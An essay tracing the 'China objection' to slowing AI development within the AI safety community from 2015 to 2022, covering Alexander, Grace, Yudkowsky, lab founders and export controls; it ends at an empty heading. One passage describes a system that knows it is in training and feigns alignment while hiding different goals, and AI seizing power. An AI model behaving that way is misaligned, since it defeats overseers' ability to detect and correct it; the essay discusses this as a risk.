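# The China objection to slowing AI: debates in the AI safety community, 2015–2022

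## The AI safety community and the idea of slowing AI, 2015–2022

The China objection is an argument against slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). According to this argument, if the West slowed down, China would carry on and take the lead, leaving the world worse off than if nobody had slowed. In the years before the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the argument came up among people who thought advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity. Although they had more reason than most to want the technology to arrive late, few of them campaigned for delay, and China was one of the reasons they gave for not doing so.

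### Who they were

The AI safety community was a loose network of researchers, forum writers, funders and institutes, mostly American and British, and in 2015 it was very small. That August, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, put the budgets of two leading institutes at about $1 million a year each. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had recently given $10 million to a third, the Future of Life Institute. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had reached readers well outside this network and become a Times best-seller. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), in The New Yorker, summarized its thesis as the claim that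 true AI might be a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

By 2022 perhaps 400 people worked on the problem full time, though other counts were closer to 100. Many came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community from outside, Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical route in which a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the web forums, takes a job at a technology company and reads safety papers in the evenings. They distinguish this community from "AI ethics" researchers and activists, who concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause.

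Much of the argument about China took place on forums, so the record consists largely of blog posts and comment threads. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community that built its own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths as a result. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, 56.5 percent of members of LessWrong, one of the main forums, work in computing. Many of the participants were therefore judging Chinese politics from outside their own field.

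### What they were afraid of

The fear centered on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, gave the basic argument in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. Very smart AI will probably have goals, meaning it will try to bring about particular things in the world, because a machine that can be told what you want and left to do it is so useful. Those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and very capable agents pursuing bad goals are likely to produce very bad results.

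Grace had published a long list of objections to this argument, and she thought each step might fail: a useful system need not maximize anything, its goals might turn out close enough to ours, and people with good tools might keep a rogue system in check. She still estimated about a 19 percent chance that the world is destroyed. The worry extended beyond her friends. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, reported that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity.

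An AI system could have bad goals even if the people building it mean well. The problem of making a system pursue what its makers intend is called alignment. One of the podcast's hosts gave an old-style example in which you ask a machine to take you to the café as quickly as possible, and it delivers you dead because you never mentioned arriving alive. Grace doubted that modern systems would fail in quite that way, since they learn from enormous numbers of examples and tend to pick up what people leave unsaid. She pictured a genie that has watched you make many pleasant trips to the café and simply repeats one. Even such a system might come to understand that it is in training and behave as its makers wish while its real goals are different. Its makers might not be able to tell. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the difficulty to chess, where a novice has much more trouble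 spotting a grandmaster's bad moves than a grandmaster has spotting a novice's.

Alignment failure is an accident risk, in which an AI system does harm that its makers did not intend, for instance by seizing power. Misuse risk is the danger that people use a working system for harm. With AI that does exactly as it is told, for example, a dictatorship might make itself impossible to remove. Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a guide for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, warned of both risks, writing that even people who could align an AI system might "end up choosing something bad for it to do."

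A person's view of the China objection depends largely on whether they worry more about accidents or misuse. Someone who mostly fears accidents will care little about the nationality of the laboratory that builds the fatal system, while for someone who mostly fears misuse, it may be the main concern.

### Why the worried people built AI companies

People with these fears founded several of the leading AI companies. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten was widely read in the community, recounted this history in an August 2022 post. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007. His co-founder Demis Hassabis had said that it might be best to pause as such systems came close and analyze them in minute detail. Alexander guessed that DeepMind's founders had hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under careful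 leadership, so that nobody would need to hurry.

OpenAI's origins are better documented, because a lawsuit between two of its founders made their emails public. Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in an essay reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. On May 25, 2015, in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, Altman told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. Since AI was coming anyway, Altman wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to get there first. A month later Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement." The May email already contains much of the China objection, with Google in the place of China.

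OpenAI has since published another email, from November 2015, in which Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI announced its founding that December. Musk said publicly that he wanted AI to be widespread, and parts of the community were appalled. Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open*, which another site attributes to the Future of Life Institute, likened the plan to sending every household instructions for a homemade nuclear bomb.

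Anthropic followed in 2021. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with at least nine colleagues and raised $124 million in a round led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The company argued that someone careful needed to have large models to study, because the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level and many safety methods work only on large models.

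Each new company also gave the others a competitor. The community calls the resulting danger a race dynamic, in which each developer cuts safety work for fear of losing to another. A laboratory with a clear lead can test a system for as long as it likes, but one whose nearest rival is three months behind may lose its lead if it tests for a fourth month. Alexander thought that OpenAI's creation had probably started such a race with DeepMind.

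These ties made talk of slowing AI awkward for reasons unrelated to China. Alexander compared the situation to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties. The companies funded safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and the field recruited from AI researchers, who mostly like AI research. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected a push for regulation to fail and leave AI researchers thinking of safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever." She answered that many AI researchers share the concern, and that none has a right to endanger everyone else. But people who cited China as a reason not to slow down may also have been thinking of friends, colleagues or an employer, and readers can seldom tell from the written arguments which motives they had.

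### What "slowing AI" meant

People meant very different things by "slowing AI." Grace thought many of her acquaintances dropped the subject because they pictured either sabotage or an implausibly perfect world treaty. Her own definition covers three kinds of slowing.

The broadest form of slowing AI is slower progress in general. This would happen if funding for AI fell, or if governments restricted the supply of the advanced chips that developers use to train their systems.

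Effort can also move from dangerous work to safer work while the total stays the same. If concern about very large models spread, for example, researchers and money might shift from making them bigger to studying how they work. The community already discussed a version of this idea, called "differential progress."

Finally, researchers might halt some category of work until they have strong grounds to think it safe, which for some systems could mean forever. Grace's favorite precedent comes from biology. In the 1970s some scientists were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, when someone realized that *E. coli* passes from person to person. Colleagues called for a moratorium, and it held even though, by Grace's account, many of the scientists opposed it. A conference at Asilomar in California then sorted the experiments into classes, set precautions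 for each, and banned the most dangerous. Grace is not sure how dangerous the work was. The case shows that a field can halt its own work for a while, though the biologists were giving up nothing comparable to the military and commercial benefits that people expect from AGI.

The China objection applies more strongly to some of these than to others. A general slowdown confined to the West would lose ground to China in every area of AI. Moving effort into safety research would lose less, particularly if the results are published and Chinese developers use them too.

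All three differ from declining to speed AI up, which was already a popular position. A person can decline by not taking a job in capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) or by not funding it. Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It also said that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. This kind of restraint requires action only from people who are already worried. Slowing AI means changing what other people do, through persuasion, regulation, public criticism or control of chips, and the objections began with this idea.

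Grace granted that the community had also considered slowing down later, when someone was about to deploy a dangerous system. Hassabis's suggested pause is one such plan. She thought the community had not seriously considered slowing AI now and openly calling it that, though she acknowledged that this diagnosis might be unfair.

### Dates, and the standing of Grace's essay

Four events serve as landmarks in the debate:

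- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beats the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- July 2017: China's State Council issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the "2017 plan"), a national strategy for AI.
- October 2022: the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and of the equipment for making them, to China.
- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

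Grace published her essay on December 22, 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, but it is still evidence of what people were saying before the release. It reports conversations from "the past many months" and a mood that Grace had observed over years. It also answers, point by point, the reasons Alexander had set out that August, the first of which was losing an arms race.

Grace was collecting these arguments in order to rebut them, though, and she warned that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community. Conversations in Washington, or elsewhere in Berkeley, might have gone differently, she said. Her essay is good evidence that people made the China objection to her, but much weaker evidence of how many of them believed it.

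## The objection stated premise by premise

Scott Alexander's essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", published on August 8, 2022, is the fullest public statement of the China objection before ChatGPT. Most of the essay is about companies, but a late section covers China under the heading "Xi-Risks", a pun on China's leader Xi Jinping and "x-risks", shorthand for existential risks.

Alexander arrives at the China objection by elimination. He asks why people who fear AI do not shame AI companies the way environmentalists shame oil companies, and answers that shame works best on the companies most sensitive to it, which in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to the companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. He asks whether we would prefer that OpenAI gets superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability)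 in 2040 or that Facebook gets it in 2044. He thinks OpenAI would probably try whatever half-baked alignment methods existed by then, even if they took extra time and money. By contrast, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible.

Alexander considers several kinds of regulation as a solution, since a law would bind Facebook as well as OpenAI. People worried about AI might join a coalition with labor unions, privacy advocates and conservatives who distrust technology companies. The big companies might help write rules that let only three of them research AGI, and only slowly. Governments might restrict training data or set technical standards. But Alexander writes, "The biggest problem is China. US regulations don't affect China." He says China treats leadership in AI as a cornerstone of its national security, because AI would serve its surveillance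 state and because beating America at something so advanced would be a source of pride. He therefore adds a third option, in which China gets superintelligence in 2048.

He calls the first two dates made up, and the third clearly is too. He also considers another pair, 2030 and 2060, and says thirty extra years might change alignment research so much that even skeptics would pay attention. He poses the three-way choice as a question and never quite answers it.

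### The six premises

Alexander's three dates compress a longer argument, which needs six premises:

1. China is close enough behind the West to take the lead in AI if the West slows down.
2. A Western slowdown would not slow China.
3. China is trying to build AGI and would go on trying.
4. China would take less care over safety than the West.
5. A Chinese win would be worse than a hurried Western one.
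6. No agreement with China could remove the problem.

If all six hold, a unilateral slowdown, meaning one that binds the West and leaves China free, does more harm than good, provided that it lasts long enough to cost the West its lead. (A lead, here, is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now.)

People who make the objection often leave out that proviso, but it matters. In Alexander's example, China would get there in 2048, so the United States could hold every American company back from 2040 to 2044 and still finish four years ahead. The objection would rule out only slowdowns of more than eight years. These dates are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any lead. A slowdown shorter than the lead narrows it without eliminating it. A developer with a rival close behind does have less time for testing, however, and an objector can fairly add that a slowdown may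 be easier to start than to end on schedule.

### What is left if a premise fails

If China is far behind, the objection limits how long the West can slow down, but it doesn't rule out slowing down at all. Alexander himself later argued along these lines in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He put the American advantage in compute (the processing power, mostly advanced chips, used to train and run AI) at about tenfold, which he thought was worth one to two years. He estimated that the safety bills then under discussion would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. With those laws in force, a country that could have trained a model 10 times as big as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as big. Rules that cheap hardly count as a slowdown, so the China objection gives little reason to oppose them.

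The objection assumes that a Western slowdown would leave China's speed unchanged. American regulations do not bind Chinese laboratories, but they may still affect them. If Chinese developers are mostly fast followers, who quickly copy the most capable systems but do not advance beyond them, they will have less to copy when those systems stop improving. Both sides would then slow down, the gap between them would stay roughly the same, and everyone would have more time for alignment research. One item on Alexander's list of regulations might even affect China directly, since he noted that technical standards set by one government have sometimes become international defaults.

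Alexander's evidence about China's intentions is that it wants to lead in AI, a broader aim than building AGI. A government can want the best surveillance cameras, factory robots and drones without pursuing AGI. If China was not trying to build AGI, a Western halt to AGI research would have left nobody in China ready to take over. The West might still have lost ground in trade or military power by slowing other kinds of AI, but governments routinely weigh such losses. An objector could reasonably reply that even if China had no AGI project in 2022, it could have started one later, perhaps after seeing that the West had stopped.

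The objection also assumes that Chinese developers would take less care than Western ones. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* supports this premise by arguing that researchers in less free societies face less criticism when they develop something dangerous. If Chinese developers would in fact be about as careful, the objection fails for accidents. Slowing down might even make an accident less likely, since a Chinese project finishing in 2048 could draw on eight more years of alignment research than an American project finishing in 2040. The risk of misuse does not depend on how careful the developers are, so someone who mainly fears misuse can give up this premise and keep the objection.

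Grace summarized Alexander as arguing that if Americans slow down, people elsewhere will be the ones "whose competence determines whether the world is destroyed" and whose values will shape whatever future remains.

People most often go wrong in comparing a Chinese win with a Western one. The Western laboratory in this argument has declined to slow down, so it builds AGI with whatever alignment methods exist at the time, yet people picture it as careful and the Chinese laboratory as reckless. Someone could think Beijing worse than Washington in every respect and still prefer a Chinese AGI that works in 2048 to an American one that kills everybody in 2040.

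Alexander came to doubt that winning mattered so much. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay he wrote after OpenAI released GPT-4, he points out that electricity made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power, and that every developed country now has it. He argues that being first would be decisive if an AI system could improve itself so fast that a six-month lead became unbridgeable overnight. But its makers would then have no chance to debug it along the way, and he expects that they would be doomed whatever their nationality. If alignment held anyway, he thinks there would be so much wealth that any ruler who was not a sadist would do, and that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all qualify.

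That last step is the weakest. A ruler does not need to be a sadist to make a bad system of government permanent, and some of Grace's friends told her they feared the other side might lock in a poorly considered version of its values while it had the chance. Alexander's case against the premise is much stronger for people who doubt that AI will improve itself overnight, because they have little reason to think that coming second would be a catastrophe.

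The remaining premise is that China and the West cannot agree to slow down together. If they could agree and check on each other, the objection would still count against the West slowing alone, but it would also be a reason to start negotiating. Alexander conceded that a deal might be no harder than alignment. Others dismissed the idea in advance. A 2019 commentary in The Washington Times told Americans not to be "fooled" by Chinese calls for international controls on AI. Grace pointed out an odd consequence of the objection. If the United States would gladly slow down if not for China, China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it only has to propose that both countries slow down and the Americans will accept.

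A person can take the objection seriously without being certain of all six premises, but doubt about each one lowers the chance that all are true. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26 percent of the time. The premises are not independent (a China set on building AGI is also less likely to sign a treaty against it), so the true figure could be much higher. Even a one-in-four chance of permanent dictatorship would justify a lot of effort to prevent it. But the objector has to weigh that chance against the risk of a hurried AGI, and cannot treat a Chinese victory as the certain result of every delay.

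### Three arguments that resemble it

The worry about a less careful Western company has the same structure as the worry about China, and Alexander's essay moves from one to the other within a few paragraphs. Altman's 2015 email to Musk about getting there before Google is another example of the worry about a Western company. But the two worries lead to opposite policies. Someone who thinks Facebook is the danger has good reason to want regulation that binds every American company, since American law reaches Facebook, while someone who thinks China is the danger and accepts the six premises has reason to oppose the same regulation. An argument that answers one worry may therefore not answer the other.

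A different argument holds that somebody will build AGI whatever anyone does, so slowing down is futile. Grace listed it separately among the replies she had heard: "for all your efforts you'll probably just die a few years later." This argument doesn't depend on nationality, and it conflicts with the China objection, which grants that a slowdown would delay AGI. In Alexander's example, the world gets eight more years, and the problem is who builds AGI at the end of them. To show that slowing is futile, one would have to show that the extra years would do no good. Grace suspected that people often skip this step and treat a temporary delay as no delay.

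The third argument, which was common in politics and business, is that the West should speed up to beat China. A 2020 House Armed Services Committee report urged the United States to concentrate on winning "the AI race," and several current or former heads of AI companies have called for moving fast on the same grounds, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes industry and national security figures using talk of a race to resist regulation of large American technology companies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can become safe by dismantling safety rules and dominating AI.

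A person can accept the China objection and still reject the call to speed up. Suppose the best American laboratory is eighteen months ahead of the best Chinese one, and China's pace does not depend on America's. Congress considers a bill that would require a license for every very large training run, and each license would take a year to get. If the bill passes, the lead shrinks to six months. Someone who accepts the objection could reasonably vote against the bill, because six months may be too little time to test a dangerous system before the Chinese laboratory catches up, and a second year-long delay would eliminate the lead.

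Now suppose Congress considers a second bill, which offers subsidies and drops safety testing so that American AGI arrives a year sooner. The lead grows to thirty months, and the world loses a year of alignment research. The China objection doesn't support this bill, because the Americans were going to finish first anyway. If Chinese developers do copy American work, they will speed up too, and the lead may not grow at all. The same legislator can vote against both bills and keep things as they are.

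Another reason to resist the second bill is that a lead helps prevent accidents only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety, and a team that always uses its lead to get further ahead never does.

The two arguments differ less as the lead shrinks, though. If the two countries were level, or China were ahead, the premises about care and values would start to count in favor of speeding up. Even then, the West could try to slow China down instead. In his 2025 essay, Alexander defended controls on chip exports to China for this reason. He complained that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, who said they feared losing to China, also wanted to sell it advanced American chips.

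### "Unilateral disarmament"

Critics of a one-sided slowdown sometimes call it unilateral disarmament. In the Cold War, this meant giving up nuclear weapons without waiting for the other side to do the same. Some campaigners, notably in Britain, called for this, and their opponents replied that a country without the bomb would be at the mercy of a country that had it. Critics who apply the phrase to AI make the same argument. They say that power is relative, so a country that stands still while its rival advances grows weaker and gets nothing in return.

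The comparison to a weapon is fair for an AI system that does what its owner wants. A country without such a system may have to obey a country that has one.

The comparison with disarmament fails if the AI system is misaligned. A country that scraps its missiles gives up some protection, and those missiles would not have launched themselves at it. A misaligned AI endangers everyone, including the country that builds it, so a country that declines to build one removes a threat to itself even if its rivals build their own. This is why Grace distinguished an arms race from what she called a suicide race. How badly the comparison fails depends on how likely the system is to be misaligned, which the word "disarmament" leaves out.

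The comparison to disarmament is misleading in smaller ways too. A country that disarms gives up weapons it already has, while one that slows AI development keeps its existing systems and adds to them more gradually. Nuclear bombs are also all or nothing. As Alexander remarks in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, nobody can build a slightly worse one that destroys half a city. A developer two years behind in AI, however, usually just has slightly worse AI.

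Safety writers seem to have rarely used the phrase about AI before 2023. It does not appear in the main texts of the debate, including Alexander's essay and Grace's restatement of his argument, which refers to losing an arms race. The closest wording comes from outside the community and well before 2015. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, replied to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had proposed that humanity give up the technologies leading to human-level AI. McGinnis wrote that "unilateral relinquishment" by the United States would only encourage rogue nations, and that regulating AI research would empower "the worst nations on earth." He argued that a treaty would fail, as nuclear disarmament had failed with Iran and North Korea, and would be harder to verify, since a bomb needs a large infrastructure and AI research "can be done in a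 garage." He proposed instead that the government fund "friendly AI," starting with a modest program of grants.

McGinnis made most of the China objection, but about rogue nations rather than China. He considered the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown. Because he did not expect AI to attack its owner, he could easily compare it with a weapon. The comparison suits Alexander and Grace's position much less well, because they took that danger seriously.

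The same reasoning was familiar in Washington from other disputes. In June 2018 the former deputy defense secretary Bob Work attacked Google for withdrawing from Project Maven, an Air Force program that uses machine learning to sort surveillance video. Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports that Work also accused the company of helping China. Laskai and Foster (2024) write that the idea of antitrust as "unilateral disarmament" has come up repeatedly. They find an early form of it in Theodore Roosevelt's 1912 presidential campaign, when he feared that breaking up large firms would leave the United States defeated in world markets.

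The word "unilateral" was accurate enough in 2022, when nearly everything on Alexander's list was something Americans would do to American companies. It fits later proposals less well. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue, Alexander has a supporter propose a pause that binds the United States and China equally, with each country monitoring the other's data centers. The opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause unilaterally. The supporter quotes Pause AI, an activist group that wants a treaty China also signs, and Yudkowsky, who does not want any country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind." Critics may have good reasons to think China would refuse such a treaty or cheat on it, but those who call the proposal unilateral disarmament assume the sixth premise, that no agreement could work, without arguing for it.

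## Who used the objection, and how often

Alexander's 2022 essay sets out the China objection clearly, but one essay cannot show how many other people believed it. Earlier documents that cite China as a reason not to slow AI would be better evidence, and there are surprisingly few. People in the AI safety community often wrote about races, but usually ones between companies, and they mostly treated racing as something to avoid.

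The gap exists partly because hardly anyone in the community publicly proposed slowing AI before 2022, so there was little reason to write against the idea.

### Races without China, 2014–2018

Bostrom described a version of the argument that named no country in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Grace quotes, a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field, and scientists protest that this is futile because "somebody, somewhere, will be motivated to pursue it." Bostrom reported this argument skeptically, remarking that researchers almost never raise it when someone proposes to give them more money. In his 2017 paper on openness in AI development, he used racing to argue for caution. If developers publish everything, the front-runner's rivals stay close behind, and the front-runner cannot pause for safety work without risking its lead.

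In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, posted in early March 2015, Altman raised something very close to the China objection in order to reject it. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the post that week. Altman wanted the American government and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, they might have to work on computers cut off from any network, and a person would have to approve each step in a system's self-improvement.

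Altman wrote that some people worry regulation would slow the United States and the technology would get "developed somewhere else first." He replied that a little regulation was unlikely to cancel the "huge head start and density of talent" of American companies. Alexander's essay made the same argument seven years later, that a slowdown shorter than the lead does not lose the lead. Altman did not name China, but people were evidently already raising the objection. Some influential people had also read his reply, since he thanked Dario Amodei ("especially Dario") and Holden Karnofsky, later a head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, for reading drafts.

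By May 2015, Altman was treating Google as the rival to beat in his emails to Musk. That December, Alexander worried in *Should AI Be Open* that open publication would let "the most careless person in the world," who could have been anywhere, set the speed of AI research.

The community's best-known statement about racing also doesn't mention China. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where they agreed on a list of principles. The one on race avoidance was that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) explained the principle on the institute's website that August, two weeks after China's State Council issued the 2017 plan. The article traced the pressure on developers to the money, prestige and market power that go to whoever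 is first.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It therefore promised that if another project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But the promise covered only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project." OpenAI would presumably not have stepped aside for a Chinese laboratory it distrusted, or for Facebook. The Charter is compatible with the China objection, then, but OpenAI did not make the objection there. (The company's 2026 principles leave the promise out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.)

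OpenAI's staff used somewhat different language with politicians. Nine days after the Charter came out, Jack Clark, who worked on policy at the company, testified to a House subcommittee about ethics, jobs and the measurement of AI progress. Clark (2018) said that success in these areas would help the United States remain "a globally competitive place to invent and apply AI." He appealed to national competition to recommend work on ethics and forecasting, rather than to oppose a slowdown.

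### China in policy work, 2018–2021

From about 2018 the community paid much more attention to China, at first mainly because it wanted to cooperate. 80,000 Hours began advising readers to become China specialists, reasoning that the world could not manage dangerous technologies without China and that very few people in the community knew the country well. Someone who takes this advice is betting against the last premise of the China objection, that no agreement with China could work.

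The community's largest investment in the subject was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in 2019. Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, provided $55 million. The founding director was Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and later run a research agency for US intelligence. CSET advised a government that was already worried about China, and people in the community still disagree about whether it made the government more or less hawkish.

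CSET's defenders remember it as a calming influence. They say its early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than people in Washington believed, and that its staff did this work partly because they thought exaggerated fears would contribute to an arms race.

Critics point to CSET's work on chips. Carrick Flynn, who had also come from the Oxford institute, recommended tighter export controls on semiconductor technology in a February 2020 CSET brief. That September, Matheny asked Congress for controls, coordinated with allies, on equipment for making advanced chips. In March 2021, CSET's Saif Khan told the Senate that such controls would help "ensure that democracies lead in advanced chips." Both Matheny and Khan had worked in the White House by the time the United States imposed its controls in October 2022. It is hard to know how much they shaped the rules, but people who want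 to stay ahead of China had reason to be pleased with the result.

Both accounts are probably right. An analyst can tell Congress that China is further behind than Congress fears and then recommend measures to keep China behind. Khan's testimony contains both attitudes, since he also urged the United States to look for ways to work with competitors, including China, and "avoid races to the bottom." Export controls are also not an argument against slowing down at home, because they lengthen the American lead by holding China back, which gives American developers more room to slow down. Some supporters liked the controls because they delayed China without directly speeding up American AI.

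The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, wanted a lead over China for its own sake. In its final report, in March 2021, it recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics, and it warned repeatedly about AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. Most people who argued for speeding up to beat China, as the commission did, were not thinking about AI that escapes human control. But the commission had some connection to the AI safety community through Matheny, who was a member.

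In a September 2021 blog post, Karnofsky described two conflicting ways of thinking about advanced AI. In the "competition" frame, the most important question is who gets the technology first, so people naturally try to help the right country or company win. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that somebody builds it carelessly, so people naturally try to reduce haste and improve relations between the competitors. Karnofsky pointed out that people in one frame often favor actions that look harmful from the other, such as pushing AI forward as fast as possible.

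He was drawn to both frames but worried that people would overrate competition by default, because helping the good guys beat the bad guys is exciting and helping your own side build AI faster can make you rich. He also expected people to be too confident about which side was the good one. A person whose career depends on how seriously others take the Chinese threat should probably be suspicious of a conclusion that requires more of their own work.

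Karnofsky also described a mixed position, in which someone who mainly wants caution might still want one country to hurry now so that it gains a long enough lead to proceed cautiously later. This position is coherent, but outsiders can't distinguish it from ordinary racing until the leader slows down. His warning is also indirect evidence that some of his readers found the competition frame attractive, since he would otherwise have had little reason to write it.

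Others in the community had given similar warnings. In 2018 two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that talking about an AI race could be dangerous whether or not one was under way. In May 2022 their colleague Haydn Belfield cautioned against assuming that a rival was racing.

### The LessWrong posts of 2022

Two LessWrong posts brought the idea of slowing AI into the open in 2022, and Alexander wrote his essay partly in response to them. The earlier one, by a user called lc, compared AGI to an Iranian nuclear bomb. lc argued that Israel keeps obstructing Iran's program even though Iran may get a bomb eventually, because every day without one is a gift. lc concluded that people who expect AGI to kill everybody should try to persuade researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI to stop working on it, and had been surprised to learn that this idea was nearly taboo.

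Most of the objections in the replies did not depend on China. Some readers feared making enemies of AI researchers, who would then ignore any later and better argument. One asked whether driving worried people out of DeepMind would leave AGI to Meta, Facebook's parent company. Another objected to the comparison with Iran, because Iran has only so many nuclear engineers, while many other laboratories would hire a researcher who left DeepMind. One reader did include the Chinese company Tencent in a list of organizations developing AI, along with Google, Microsoft, Facebook, the Russian bank Sberbank and America's National Security Agency. Another noted that stopping AGI would take political will in China as well as the West.

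China was more prominent in the replies to *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* (2022), whose author used the name Norman Borlaug. Borlaug proposed to delay AI with deliberately burdensome regulation. A federal committee would approve every new model, researchers would need an ethics board's permission to publish, and a publicity campaign would stress bias and lost jobs. The plan also included recruiting effective altruists in China, ideally with connections high in the Communist Party. Borlaug expected other governments to copy an American law because they had readily copied each other during the COVID pandemic.

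Readers doubted this. One thought that persuading the Chinese government to restrict its own access to AI would be "about as hard as AI alignment." Another gave a careful version of the China objection on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that if AI slowed down in the countries where safety-minded people had influence, those countries would fall behind and safety-minded people would lose most of their chance to affect how AI turned out. The same reader added that if China caught up just as AI was starting to look economically and militarily important, American politicians might "hit the gas," which would undo some of the delay and could start an international race.

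In the second half of this argument, unlike in Alexander's, the harm comes from an American reaction. A reader could doubt that China would ever build AGI, or that a Chinese AGI would be worse than an American one, and still worry that a frightened Congress would throw out every safety rule. To cause that reaction, a slowdown would only have to shrink the gap between the two countries enough to alarm Congress.

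The commenter introduced these points with the word "unoriginally." This is some of the best evidence that the objection was familiar by the summer of 2022, because the commenter was using the objection and expected readers to know it already.

The discussion soon moved from countries to companies. Someone raised a "country-agnostic version of that argument": if companies with safety-minded staff slow down, they fall behind other companies. The first commenter mostly agreed but added that a developer with a lead has some slack. Another reader suspected the first commenter of working for a large AI company and asked for disclosure. The commenter declined and advised readers to assume a conflict of interest.

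The person who shared Borlaug's post on the Effective Altruism Forum also quoted a Twitter thread by Kerry Vaughan, a former effective altruism organizer. Vaughan wrote that the AGI companies were causing the problem that AI safety researchers were trying to solve. Vaughan said a number of people in the community basically agreed but thought that Vaughan, or at least the movement's leading figures, should not say so. Vaughan left their reasons for a later thread, and the quoted thread does not mention China.

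### Yudkowsky's many builders

Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in the community, did not think in 2022 that persuading the leading laboratories to stop would save anyone. In his "death with dignity" essay, which Grace quotes, he imagines that DeepMind and Anthropic both back off and Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world perhaps a year later. His reasoning resembles the China objection, but the competitor he names is American.

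His *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the general argument. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so, and the computing power required will keep falling. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

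In Yudkowsky's argument, China is one of the places where someone might build AGI, but the argument doesn't depend on China. A treaty with Beijing would not satisfy him if Facebook carried on, nor would a law binding Facebook if the sixth developer were in a third country. His argument also doesn't address whose values would win, since he expected all of these developers to fail at alignment. It implies that a partial slowdown would gain little time, whereas the China objection is that a partial slowdown would make things worse.

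The later positions of both Yudkowsky and OpenAI's leaders grew out of this concern about the number of developers. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs. He wrote that if the United States went first, it would need to convince China that it was not seeking an advantage. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever cited the growing number of developers and the falling cost as reasons stopping would be so difficult. They thought it would take something like "a global surveillance regime."

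### How much weight it carried

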